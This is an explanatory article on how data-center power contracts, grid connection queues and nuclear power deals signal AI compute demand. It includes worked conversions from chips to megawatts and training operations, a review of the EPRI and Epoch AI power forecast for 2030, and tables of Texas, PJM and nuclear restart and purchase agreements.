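# Data-center power contracts and grid connection requests as signals of AI compute demand

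## How a data center gets its electricity

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment to cool them. The largest ones under construction serve artificial intelligence, and one campus can draw as much power as a city. Few places on the grid have that much to spare, so developers must arrange the supply in advance. They apply for a connection, wait while engineers study its effect on the grid, sign contracts, and often pay for new lines. Much of this paperwork becomes public through regulators' dockets, grid operators' reports and company announcements.

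People who watch for rapid AI progress follow power contracts and grid connection requests because a company arranges power before its chips run, and the chips run before outsiders see a new model. The models that matter most here are frontier models, the most capable of their time. According to *AI energy use* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the power required to train frontier models was doubling annually as of 2025. The record for the electrical capacity of the computing hardware at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A company that expects to train far larger models in a few years therefore has to arrange power early, and these records may show it doing so. They are a useful signal only to the extent that the requested power will eventually feed working computers, and that this power tracks frontier training rather than the many other things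 data centers do.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity a 1 MW load uses in one hour. A campus that draws 500 MW day and night uses about 4.4 million MWh in a year. Connection requests are in megawatts because the wires and transformers must be able to handle the rate of use. Electricity bills are based mostly on megawatt-hours.

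A 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). ERCOT (2026), which runs the grid in most of Texas, equates 75 MW with the demand of 18,750 homes, or 250,000 homes per gigawatt. Both figures are reasonable, but they use different measures of household demand. Epoch AI's works out at 1 kilowatt per home, close to what an American home averages over a year, while ERCOT's works out at 4 kilowatts, which is what a Texan home draws during the grid's busiest hours.

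A grid needs enough plants and wires to meet peak demand, the highest rate at which all customers together draw power, even if that peak lasts only an hour. The Texas record is 91.1 GW, set on July 22, 2026, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). Homes and offices use much less than their peak most of the time. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Department of Energy, points out that planners have often assumed a data center runs at its maximum at all hours. On that assumption, a 500 MW campus adds 500 MW to the peak, a little over half a percent of the Texas record.

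Announcements also differ in whether they report IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, and facility power adds cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI considers a PUE of about 1.3 typical. At that ratio, a campus with 500 MW of facility power has room for roughly 385 MW of computers, but the utility has to supply all 500 MW.

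### Who is involved

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often train their models on computers that another company owns. The owner may be a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle). Google and Meta also train their own models. A developer secures land and power for a site, often before it has a tenant, although in AI news "developer" usually means the AI company. Any of these firms may apply for power. Epoch AI lists one campus under the joint name Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is also an Oracle site. Amazon or Oracle can apply for power without naming the AI company that will use the computers.

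The utility owns the local wires and has an obligation to serve customers in its territory. Utilities with private shareholders earn their profit on the infrastructure they build, so a 500 MW customer is attractive but risky. If the utility underestimates demand, the grid may run short of power, and if it overestimates, it may own plants and lines that nobody needs. Powell and colleagues note that regulators can refuse to let the utility recover the cost of that unneeded infrastructure from customers.

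In much of the country, a grid operator, rather than the individual utilities, runs the high-voltage transmission system for a whole region. Examples include ERCOT and PJM, which covers the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. In places without a regional operator, such as Oregon, the utilities run the transmission system themselves.

Each state has an electricity regulator, usually called a public utility commission, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states. The law firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report (2026) summarizes how FERC now describes this division. FERC regulates the rates and terms of interstate transmission service, including the studies that determine what upgrades are needed to supply a large customer. States regulate the terms of retail sales and decide who may sell to retail customers and where a data center may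 go. FERC oversees six regional grid operators, but not ERCOT, because the Texas grid lies within one state and is largely separate from neighboring grids.

The boundary between state and federal authority over grid connections is shifting. States have historically regulated the connection of retail customers, and FERC had never asserted jurisdiction over it before 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. In June of that year, FERC ordered all six operators to justify or rewrite their rules for large customers. In October, it rejected most of a PJM proposal, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. PJM had wanted to cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation, but FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.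 Anyone following a particular campus therefore has to check the records of more than one agency.

### One 500 MW campus, from land to full load

Texas is a useful example because it recently wrote down rules that many states leave to individual utilities. Suppose a developer wants to build a 500 MW campus there.

The process begins with a land option: the developer pays a landowner for the right to buy a site at an agreed price within a set period. The option costs far less than the land, and the developer can let it lapse. Outsiders usually see nothing, or at most a notice in the county land records under an unfamiliar company's name.

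The developer then files a connection request, a formal application to draw 500 MW at that site. ERCOT has a special procedure for any single site of 75 MW or more. Under the rule that the state commission adopted in September 2026, the applicant pays a flat $100,000 for the first study, Novaknown reports. For this campus that is $200 per megawatt. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, also requires the applicant to show control of the site and disclose whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas. An earlier draft of the commission's rule, which the legal news site Mondaq described, would have accepted a purchase option or a lease instead of ownership as proof of control. At this point the developer has promised almost nothing and has no duty to build.

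The request is now in the load queue, the list of customers waiting to connect. The public mostly sees the total. In August 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 projects with requests totaling over 474 GW, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Powell and colleagues found that there is often little public information about which projects are in a queue, who owns them, where they are or how they are progressing.

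Next, engineers study how 500 MW of new demand would affect the surrounding grid and which lines or substations would need upgrades. ERCOT used to study one project at a time, but each new large project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which led to costly restudies. In June 2026 it adopted a batch process that studies all eligible projects together. ERCOT sorts applicants for the first batch, "Batch Zero", by how much earlier study they have completed. Some keep the capacity they received through that earlier work. (ERCOT calls these "base load", which elsewhere in the industry means constant demand.) Others enter as "studied load" and may receive all of the capacity they requested, part of it, or a place in a later batch. The remaining applicants wait. Our developer may therefore request 500 MW and receive 300 MW, or none yet. By this point it has supplied technical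 studies and data as well as the fee. The result is due to become public when ERCOT publishes its transmission plan.

ERCOT first scheduled that plan for fall 2027. But on August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the process and required that it be finished before any of them moved forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). In response, ERCOT delayed Batch Zero, the trade publication Utility Dive reported.

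If the study goes well, the developer has to commit, mainly through an electric service agreement. This is a binding contract with the utility for a stated capacity, usually with minimum payments whether or not the customer uses the power. Texas rules use the term "interconnection agreement", and in much of the state the customer buys the energy itself from a separate retailer. In ERCOT's batch process, developers learn their allocation first and then have a deadline to post financial security and prove that they control the land. According to Mondaq, one form of security acceptable under Senate Bill 6 is a refundable amount set in dollars per megawatt. The commitment is much firmer than a connection request, but a developer whose security is refundable can still withdraw at limited cost. Utilities often report the total capacity under such contracts to regulators or investors, but the customer's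 name and the price are frequently confidential.

Construction costs far more than the earlier stages. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that a large AI site typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so this campus would cost about $15 billion. Around two-thirds of that is for computing hardware, which usually arrives after the buildings are up, so an empty building represents a much smaller investment than a full one. The project is also hard to hide by this stage. Epoch AI measures the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, uses them to estimate how much power a site can use, and checks the estimate against permits and company disclosures.

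Once the utility has finished its substation and lines, it can energize the site. The campus can then draw power, but it may still draw very little. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that the commission's final rule extended the energization deadlines it had proposed in March. According to Novaknown, a utility now has to tell ERCOT about unused capacity only when the project is 24 months behind its energization schedule. The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's security and returns the rest. Until that happens, a campus can hold capacity it doesn't use.

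The last stage is the ramp, when buildings open one after another and fill with machines, which can take a long time. Epoch AI concluded from satellite images from September 2025 that the first two buildings of the Abilene campus were probably in full operation. A photograph in DiGangi's article shows other sections still under construction eleven months later. Companies do not always say when each phase will open, so the figure in an announcement often describes a campus as it will be years later. The utility's meter records actual consumption, but utilities rarely publish a single customer's readings.

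### The load queue and the generator queue

Power plants also have to apply for a grid connection, and they wait on a separate list called the generator queue. Press reports often confuse it with the load queue, which is easy to do when a headline mentions only gigawatts "waiting to connect to the grid". A longer load queue means that more customers say they want electricity, whereas a longer generator queue means that more companies say they want to produce it.

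The connection process is also more orderly for generators than for large loads. Powell and colleagues describe a largely standardized process in which plants and storage projects file applications and pass through defined studies. Utilities have tended to handle large customers case by case, without a formal queue, and only some grid operators have begun to standardize the work. The threshold for a "large" load also varies. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, starts at 10 MW for lower-voltage connections and 50 MW for higher-voltage ones, while ERCOT starts at 75 MW. Totals from different regions are therefore not directly comparable. Load queues also include requests from factories, hydrogen plants and cryptocurrency mines.

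One project can appear in both lists. If the 500 MW campus plans its own 500 MW gas plant and wants both on the grid, it may file one request as a customer and another as a generator. Adding the queues together would then count 1,000 MW of demand where there is at most 500 MW. The two processes may eventually merge in some regions. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reported in November that PJM has proposed to study both kinds of request in a single one-year review.

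### Buying energy and the right to draw it

Technology companies also announce power purchase agreements (PPAs), in which the buyer agrees to buy a power plant's output for many years on set terms. The buyer gets a predictable price and often a claim to clean energy, while the steady income helps the plant's owner borrow the money to build.

A PPA does not give a data center the right to connect to the grid. The plant may be hundreds of miles from the buyer's computers, and some PPAs deliver no electricity to the buyer; the parties only settle the difference between an agreed price and the market price. To draw 500 MW at a particular site, a company still needs a grid connection with that much capacity. It doesn't need a PPA to get one, because it can buy ordinary supply from the utility or, in much of Texas, from a retailer. Powell and colleagues note that, in almost all cases, even sites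 with their own generation are not designed to run in isolation and must still connect to the grid.

Megawatts also mean different things in the two kinds of contract. In a connection agreement, they are the most power the campus may draw, while in a PPA they are usually the most the plant can produce. A solar farm reaches its maximum only in strong sun. If a 500 MW solar farm averages a quarter of its maximum, it generates about 1.1 million MWh a year, a quarter of what the 500 MW campus would use at full load. A nuclear reactor runs near its maximum most of the time, so a megawatt in a reactor contract is much closer to a megawatt of data-center demand. However, the buyer may use the reactor's output to cover data centers it already runs.

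## From planned computing to megawatts

Power contracts and grid connection requests list capacity in megawatts, while AI companies plan in chips and in the number of operations a training run needs. We can convert between these units with a few multiplications and roughly estimate how much training a campus could support.

### From chips to facility power

Companies train AI models on specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Running a chip takes much more electricity than its own rating. It shares a server with ordinary processors, memory and networking hardware, the servers depend on switches and management machines, and the building has to get rid of the heat. The basic formula is:

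*facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × PUE*

Server power per chip is the power of a full server divided by the number of AI chips in it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies this by 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the servers. It uses PUE at peak load, with a default of 1.2 for hyperscalers, which tend to run efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else.

In Nvidia's GB200 systems, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside it. Epoch AI multiplies the three overheads (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) to get 2.44 watts of facility power for each watt of GPU power. At full load, about 41% of the electricity that reaches such a campus therefore goes to the GPUs.

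OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene is a good worked example because Crusoe, the company building it, disclosed the chip count. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the design has 1.2 GW of facility power and eight buildings with 50,000 Blackwell chips each (Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H100). That is 3 kW for each of the 400,000 chips. Dividing by 2.44 gives about 1.2 kW for the GPU alone. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, lists the B200, a Blackwell GPU, at 1 kW, so the public figures agree reasonably well. At 3 kW per chip, the 500 MW campus in the previous section would hold about 167,000 Blackwell chips.

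### From chips to training operations

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, usually called training compute:

*training operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds*

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30–40%, according to EPRI, partly because chips wait for data from memory or from one another. A chip at 35% utilization can still draw most of its rated power.

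Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 1.979×10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the peak rate of a single Nvidia H100. The H100's peak rate is about half that on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Each Blackwell chip at Abilene counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so the whole campus has 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

Suppose OpenAI gave the entire campus to one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 35% utilization. With 16-bit numbers the total would be:

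*1.0 million × 0.99×10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 3×10²⁷ operations*

With 8-bit numbers it would be about 6×10²⁷. When EPRI's paper came out in August 2025, most recent models had used 16-bit training. Epoch AI now believes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, so the higher figure may be more relevant. That figure assumes that utilization stays the same, but EPRI warned that utilization might fall at lower precision.

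The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10²⁶ operations. Abilene could repeat it in 17 days at the 16-bit rate. But companies often keep their training compute secret, so there have probably been larger runs. The New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). That run would take Abilene about a month.

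Some frontier models need far less. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later training stages that follow the initial pass through the data, as backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Abilene could do that much in three or four days. (A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.)

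So a 100-day training run on the whole campus would be three to six times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, depending on the number format. Abilene's power contract is equally compatible with a plan for such a run and with a plan to train several smaller models while serving users.

### The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast

The same arithmetic works for trends. If training runs grow fourfold in a year, power does not have to grow fourfold, because newer chips do more operations per watt and a longer run spreads the work over more days. EPRI and Epoch AI express this as:

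*power growth = training compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run length growth)*

Recent estimates have training compute growing 4× a year, hardware efficiency improving by 40% a year and training runs lengthening by 26% a year. Dividing 4 by 1.40 × 1.26 gives power growth of about 2.3× a year, close to the 2.2× measured directly from the hardware behind the largest models.

The projection to 2030 uses different inputs. It assumes that training compute keeps growing at 4.2× a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, while efficiency improves by 33–52% a year and run length grows by only 10–20%. The higher efficiency figure includes a one-time doubling from the switch to 8-bit training. Combining many sets of values drawn at random from these ranges gave median power growth of 2.6× a year, with the middle 80% of results between 2.2× and 2.9×.

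The forecast starts from roughly 100 MW in early 2025, though its fitted trend passes through about 80 MW at that date. Starting from 80 MW, five years of growth at 2.2× a year gives 4 GW, and 2.9× a year gives 16 GW. These figures match the forecast of 4–16 GW for the largest single training run in 2030, which is about three to thirteen times the power of the Abilene data center.

The width of that range comes mostly from training compute. The table below varies one input at a time across its range and holds the others near the middle (4.2×, 42% and 15%). Setting all the inputs to these middle values gives about 9 GW.

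| Input varied | Range per year | Largest run in 2030 | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6–4.9× | 4.2–19.5 GW | 4.7 |
| Hardware efficiency | 33–52% | 6.4–12.5 GW | 2.0 |
| Run length | 10–20% | 7.3–11.2 GW | 1.5 |

The comparison may slightly understate the uncertainty in the lower two rows. The compute range is a 90% confidence interval, whereas EPRI describes the efficiency figures as two plausible scenarios, not limits.

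Run length also matters more than its row suggests, because it is the main reason the forecast lies above the historical trend. Many recent frontier runs lasted around 100 days, and *Scaling Intelligence* cites earlier work that found runs should not exceed 14 or 15 months. Beyond that point, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish at the same time with a better model. If runs could keep lengthening by 26% a year, the middle estimate for 2030 would drop from 9 GW to under 6 GW.

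The forecast assumes that when training runs stop getting longer, companies will keep compute on trend by buying more chips, which will require more power. This assumption is uncertain because companies could instead accept slower growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, so there is a lot to replace. EPRI and Epoch AI recognized the problem and published the historical 2.2× trend alongside the forecast as a more conservative line, which ends near the bottom of the range, at about 4 GW.

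### Checking the forecast against newer figures

Sixteen months later, the newer evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models is growing at 5× a year. Using that rate in the formula, with the other inputs unchanged, would give more than 20 GW in 2030. The higher rate isn't evidence of an acceleration, because it covers only language models, while the forecast's 4.2× covers frontier models of every kind since 2018.

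Construction fits the lower end better. The record for a single site's IT power doubles every ten months, which is growth of 2.3× a year. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is due to reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, enough for the 1–2 GW training run that EPRI and Epoch AI expected by then. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need either a larger site than any Epoch AI currently lists or several campuses working together, as Google has already done by training Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas. Epoch AI lists only projects that have broken ground, and a site for 2030 may not have done so yet.

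The most direct check would be the power draw of actual training runs, but the data are poor. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg tracks the highest power draw of any training run in Epoch AI's model database. In August 2026 it was still just over 100 MW, while the forecast implied around 280–440 MW by then. Taken at face value, the forecast was clearly too high. However, the database can only include models whose hardware is known or can be estimated, and Poleg warns that its coverage of power is sparse.

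Run backward, the formula implies that GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ operations would take about 330,000 H100-equivalents, assuming a 100-day run at 35% utilization with 16-bit numbers. On Abilene's chips that is 400 MW of facility power, or 200 MW with 8-bit numbers. The length of the run is a guess, and a shorter one would need more power. Still, the result is near the forecast and well above the recorded 100 MW, so the gap looks more like missing disclosure than a slowdown.

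EPRI and Epoch AI did not model the supply of power plants, transmission lines or equipment in detail, and they said it was unclear whether a 10 GW training run would be feasible by 2030.

### Why megawatts understate growth in computing

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports the ten-month doubling time for power. Epoch AI also tracks the record for computing capacity at a single site, which doubles every seven months. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus campus in May 2026.

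Dividing the annual growth in computing by the annual growth in power gives the gain in computing per watt. Computing capacity that doubles every seven months grows by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3×, a year, and power that doubles every ten months grows by 2^(12/10), or about 2.3×. The ratio is 1.43, so each watt supports about 43% more computing every year and twice as much after 23 months. Over two years, the record site's power would grow about fivefold and its computing capacity almost elevenfold, so tracking power alone would understate the growth in computing.

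The 43% is close to the 40% annual improvement that EPRI gives for leading AI chips, but this is limited confirmation because Epoch AI's estimate already includes the chip trend. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates computing capacity by multiplying the site's power by the efficiency of the chips its owner was probably buying. The growth rate is also based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied them at random to imitate measurement error, growth in computing ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, and at the low end it would be no faster than growth in power. Chip specifications provide independent evidence that computing per watt is rising, but the exact gain is uncertain.

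Epoch AI expects another Stargate campus, in Milam County, Texas, to have 1.2 GW of facility power when it is finished in late 2028, the same as Abilene. It projects that the Milam County campus will have the computing power of 2.5 million H100s, compared with 1.0 million at Abilene, because it will get newer chips. Epoch AI extrapolated this figure from the efficiency trend, not from a known chip order. Even so, two 1.2 GW connection requests filed two years apart probably represent quite different amounts of computing.

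Chips in use in the same year can also differ in how much computing they provide per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 GW earlier in 2026. That is roughly 640,000 per gigawatt, compared with 830,000 at Abilene. A company that replaces old chips with new ones in an existing building can raise its computing capacity without making a new request to the utility, in which case the power records would show no change.

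Training compute has grown roughly fourfold each year while power has grown 2.2-fold. The difference comes from longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic, which add operations without adding megawatts.

### How large the errors are

For most sites, nobody outside the company knows the chip count, so Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the cooling has to be able to remove it. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. To estimate IT power, it multiplies that capacity by the number of units in a satellite image and divides by an overhead factor, because some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies.

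Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling at a Google data center in Omaha from its seven cooling towers with two fans each. The water flow in a permit document gives 212 MW. The method is much less accurate if the equipment is misidentified. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

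A known chip count gives a more reliable estimate, and several independent sources are better still. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. It settled on 147 MW, which across eight buildings gives the 1.2 GW in the worked example. Across all sites, it expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene's IT power at 824 MW. Applying that margin gives a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW, although the disclosed chip count should make this estimate more accurate than most.

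The Abilene site draws 824 MW without cooling and 1.2 GW with it. Vantage describes the Stargate campus it is developing in Shackelford County, Texas, as 1.4 GW, but that figure covers only IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the facility will need about 2 GW, because the summers are hot and its closed-loop cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling. Treating the 1.4 GW as facility power would underestimate the load on the local grid by about 30%.

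Capacity also differs from consumption. According to Epoch AI, the data centers in its database typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, a 1.2 GW campus would average 720–960 MW and use 6.3–8.4 million MWh a year, compared with 10.5 million at constant full load. PUE also differs between peak and average conditions. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak, when hot weather pushes cooling demand to its highest.

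An error of a factor of 1.4 is large when estimating what one campus can train, but it matters less for the trend. If the record site's power doubles every ten months, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in about five months, so the error shifts the date at which power reaches a given level by only that much. Mixing IT power and facility power in one series is a more serious problem, because switching from one to the other can look like five months of growth that never happened.

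## Nuclear restarts and long-term power purchase agreements

Nuclear contracts are probably the best-known sign that AI companies expect to need more power. Since 2024, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have agreed to buy up to about 15 GW in US deals built around nuclear plants, enough for a dozen campuses the size of Abilene. But most of that would come from plants that are already running, and at most about 2.5 GW of new supply is due before 2030.

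### How a closed reactor returns to service

Owners often close a reactor because it loses money, even though its main machinery may have decades of use left. Three US reactors that closed between 2019 and 2022 are now being returned to service: Crane in Pennsylvania, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Palisades in Michigan. Crane is the former Three Mile Island unit 1, next to the unit that partly melted down in 1979.

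Palisades is the furthest along. Its previous owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022 and transferred the license to the nuclear company Holtec for decommissioning. Workers removed the fuel within weeks, but Holtec soon announced that it would restart the plant instead, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

A restart begins with inspection and repair. At Palisades, inspectors found cracks in the tubes of the steam generators, which transfer heat from the reactor's water to the water that drives the turbine. Holtec lined the damaged tubes with metal sleeves. Holtec finished its last major project only in mid-2026, as World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026) reported, and then moved on to routine maintenance and testing.

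The owner also needs permission to operate. Once the owner has certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a reactor has closed for good, the license no longer allows the plant to run. The United States has no standard procedure for reversing this, so owners ask for an exemption and license amendments. Constellation, which owns Crane, has filed one exemption request and three amendment requests. The NRC finished its environmental review of that restart in September, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

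Holtec began loading fuel at Palisades at the end of August 2026, but in September one fuel assembly tilted after the handling machine released it. Loading stopped until engineers had designed and built a special machine to retrieve the assembly, which took two weeks. All 204 assemblies are now in place.

Finally, the plant needs a grid connection, and a closed plant may have lost some of its rights to one. FERC has allowed Constellation to provide part of Crane's connection by transferring 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In PJM, these rights let a plant earn money for being available at peak demand.

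### Where the three restarts stand

On November 30, 2026, Palisades was in cold shutdown, with fuel in the reactor but the cooling water below 200°F and at atmospheric pressure. Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the plant, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise power in steps. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had said in October that the plant would restart before the end of the year (Combs, 2026, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*), which left one month for these steps. Holtec's original target was late 2025, so even a restart with a familiar design and a license already in hand can run a year late.

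Two suppliers to rural electric cooperatives have agreed to buy the 805 MW from the Palisades restart, so it is not an AI deal. Wolverine Power Cooperative in Michigan takes up to two-thirds, and Hoosier Energy in Indiana takes the rest. Counting all three restarts as AI demand overstates the total by more than half, because the other two, Crane and Duane Arnold, together come to only 1,450 MW.

Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the Crane nuclear plant for 20 years. Constellation, the plant's owner, said in September 2026 that the restart was ahead of schedule and would return 835 MW to the grid in 2027.

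Duane Arnold is further off. Its owner, NextEra Energy, plans to restart the 615 MW reactor by early 2029 and sell most of its power to Google for 25 years. Iowa's utility regulator approved the project in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). As of September, it still needed approval from federal regulators, according to Stan's *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (2026).

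Both contracts run well past 2034, when the plants' previous licenses were due to expire. If Crane restarts in 2027, a license to 2034 would cover about seven years of Microsoft's 20-year contract. A license to the same date for Duane Arnold would cover about five years of Google's 25-year contract. The remaining years depend on license extensions, and Constellation has said it will seek one for Crane to 2054.

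### Why a 20-year buyer matters

Constellation estimated in 2024 that the Crane restart would cost $1.6 billion. Repaying that over 20 years at 8% interest would take about $163 million a year. I assumed these loan terms for illustration, and they are a poor guide to Constellation's actual terms.

At 90% of its maximum output, the plant would generate 6.6 million MWh a year, so it has to earn about $25 per MWh to repay the cost of the restart, on top of what it spends on fuel and staff. If the market price fell by $10 per MWh, revenue would drop by $66 million a year, or 40% of the annual repayment. Lenders are much more comfortable lending if a company like Microsoft has already agreed on a price.

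Long-term buyers also pay for uprates, which are upgrades to the turbines, steam generators and control systems that raise an existing reactor's output. In October 2026, Google and Constellation agreed on uprates at 11 reactors. The uprates will add 890 MW for more than $4.3 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). That is about $4.8 million per megawatt, compared with $1.9 million for Crane. On the same loan terms, the uprates would have to earn about $62 per MWh before any operating costs, and few owners would risk relying on market prices alone for that. *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026), Google's own account of the deal, describes the company as an anchor customer whose commitment gives Constellation enough certainty about revenue to invest.

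Federal loans add to the finance that buyers provide. The Department of Energy has lent $1 billion for Crane and up to $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold. World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026) reports that the department has also made a conditional commitment of up to $5 billion for work across Constellation's fleet. The deals therefore reflect federal nuclear policy as well as the buyers' need for power.

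### What the buyer pays for

Suppose a technology company agrees to buy 500 MW from a reactor at $70 per MWh. In a financial PPA, the reactor's owner sells the electricity on the open market, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and $70. The company buys ordinary electricity for its data center. The table shows one hour at full output, assuming the reactor and the data center face the same market price.

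| One hour, 500 MWh | Market price $50 | Market price $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor owner's market sales | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Settlement | Buyer pays $10,000 | Owner pays $10,000 |
| Reactor owner's total revenue | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Data center's ordinary electricity | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Buyer's total cost | $35,000 | $35,000 |

Both sides end up with a fixed price of $70, but the protection is weaker if prices differ by location. If the price is $90 at the reactor and $100 at the data center, the buyer's cost rises to $40,000 an hour. A company with no data center could sign the same contract and would gain or lose $10,000 an hour as the price moved.

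With physical supply through the grid, the seller delivers electricity to the buyer's meters and charges $70 per MWh. The buyer also pays to use the wires. If that costs $10 per MWh, the hour's 500 MWh cost $40,000, the same as under a financial PPA with the same delivery charge. Physical supply is better evidence of actual demand than a financial PPA because the buyer needs somewhere to use the power, but the contract may not show where. Amazon's deal for 690 MW from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, for example, comes with a retail supply agreement for Amazon's operations across PJM's 13 states, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026).

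A campus beside the plant can take power over a private line. If it avoids the delivery charge, it pays only $35,000 an hour and saves about $44 million a year. But it may still rely on the grid when the reactor stops for refueling, and other customers would then pay for wires the campus uses.

In March 2024, Amazon paid Talen Energy, the majority owner of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, $650 million for a neighboring data center campus with room for up to 960 MW. PJM asked FERC to let the campus draw 480 MW directly from the plant, up from 300 MW. The utilities Exelon and American Electric Power argued that this could shift up to $140 million a year in grid costs to other customers. FERC rejected the request 2–1 in November 2024, finding that PJM had not justified the special terms.

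Amazon and Talen changed the contract in June 2025. Amazon would now buy up to 1,920 MW through 2042, delivered through the grid, and could use some of it at other sites in Pennsylvania. The deal doubled in size after the earlier setback, so Amazon evidently wanted the power more than the private line. The new terms made it harder to tell from the contract how much computing would take place on the Susquehanna campus. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write rules for campuses beside power plants.

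### The main deals

The table covers US deals. The megawatts are what the buyer has agreed to take or support, and the dates are the companies' targets.

| Buyer | Plant | MW | Term | First delivery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Crane | 835 | 20 years | 2027 | Restart |
| Google | Duane Arnold | 615 (Google takes most) | 25 years | Early 2029 | Restart |
| Google | 11 Constellation reactors | 890 | 20 years | By 2028, complete by end of 2032 | Uprates |
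| Google | Constellation's existing PJM plants | 2,700 | 15 years | Not public | Operating |
| Google | Vogtle and Hatch | About 96 | Not public | Not public | Uprates |
| Google | Kairos Power reactors | 500 | Not public | 2030, complete by 2035 | Unbuilt |
| Amazon | Susquehanna | 1,920 | Through 2042 | Under way, full volume by 2032 | Operating |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 20 years | New capacity 2030–2032 | 500 operating, 190 uprates |
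| Amazon | Comanche Peak (Vistra) | 1,200 | 20 years | 2027 | Operating |
| Amazon | X-energy reactors, Washington State | 320 at first | Not public | 2030s | Unbuilt |
| Meta | Clinton | 1,121 | 20 years | June 2027 | Operating, with a 30 MW uprate |
| Meta | Perry and Davis-Besse (Vistra) | 2,176 | 20 years | Late 2026 | Operating |
| Meta | Three Vistra plants | 433 | 20 years | Early 2030s, complete by 2034 | Uprates |
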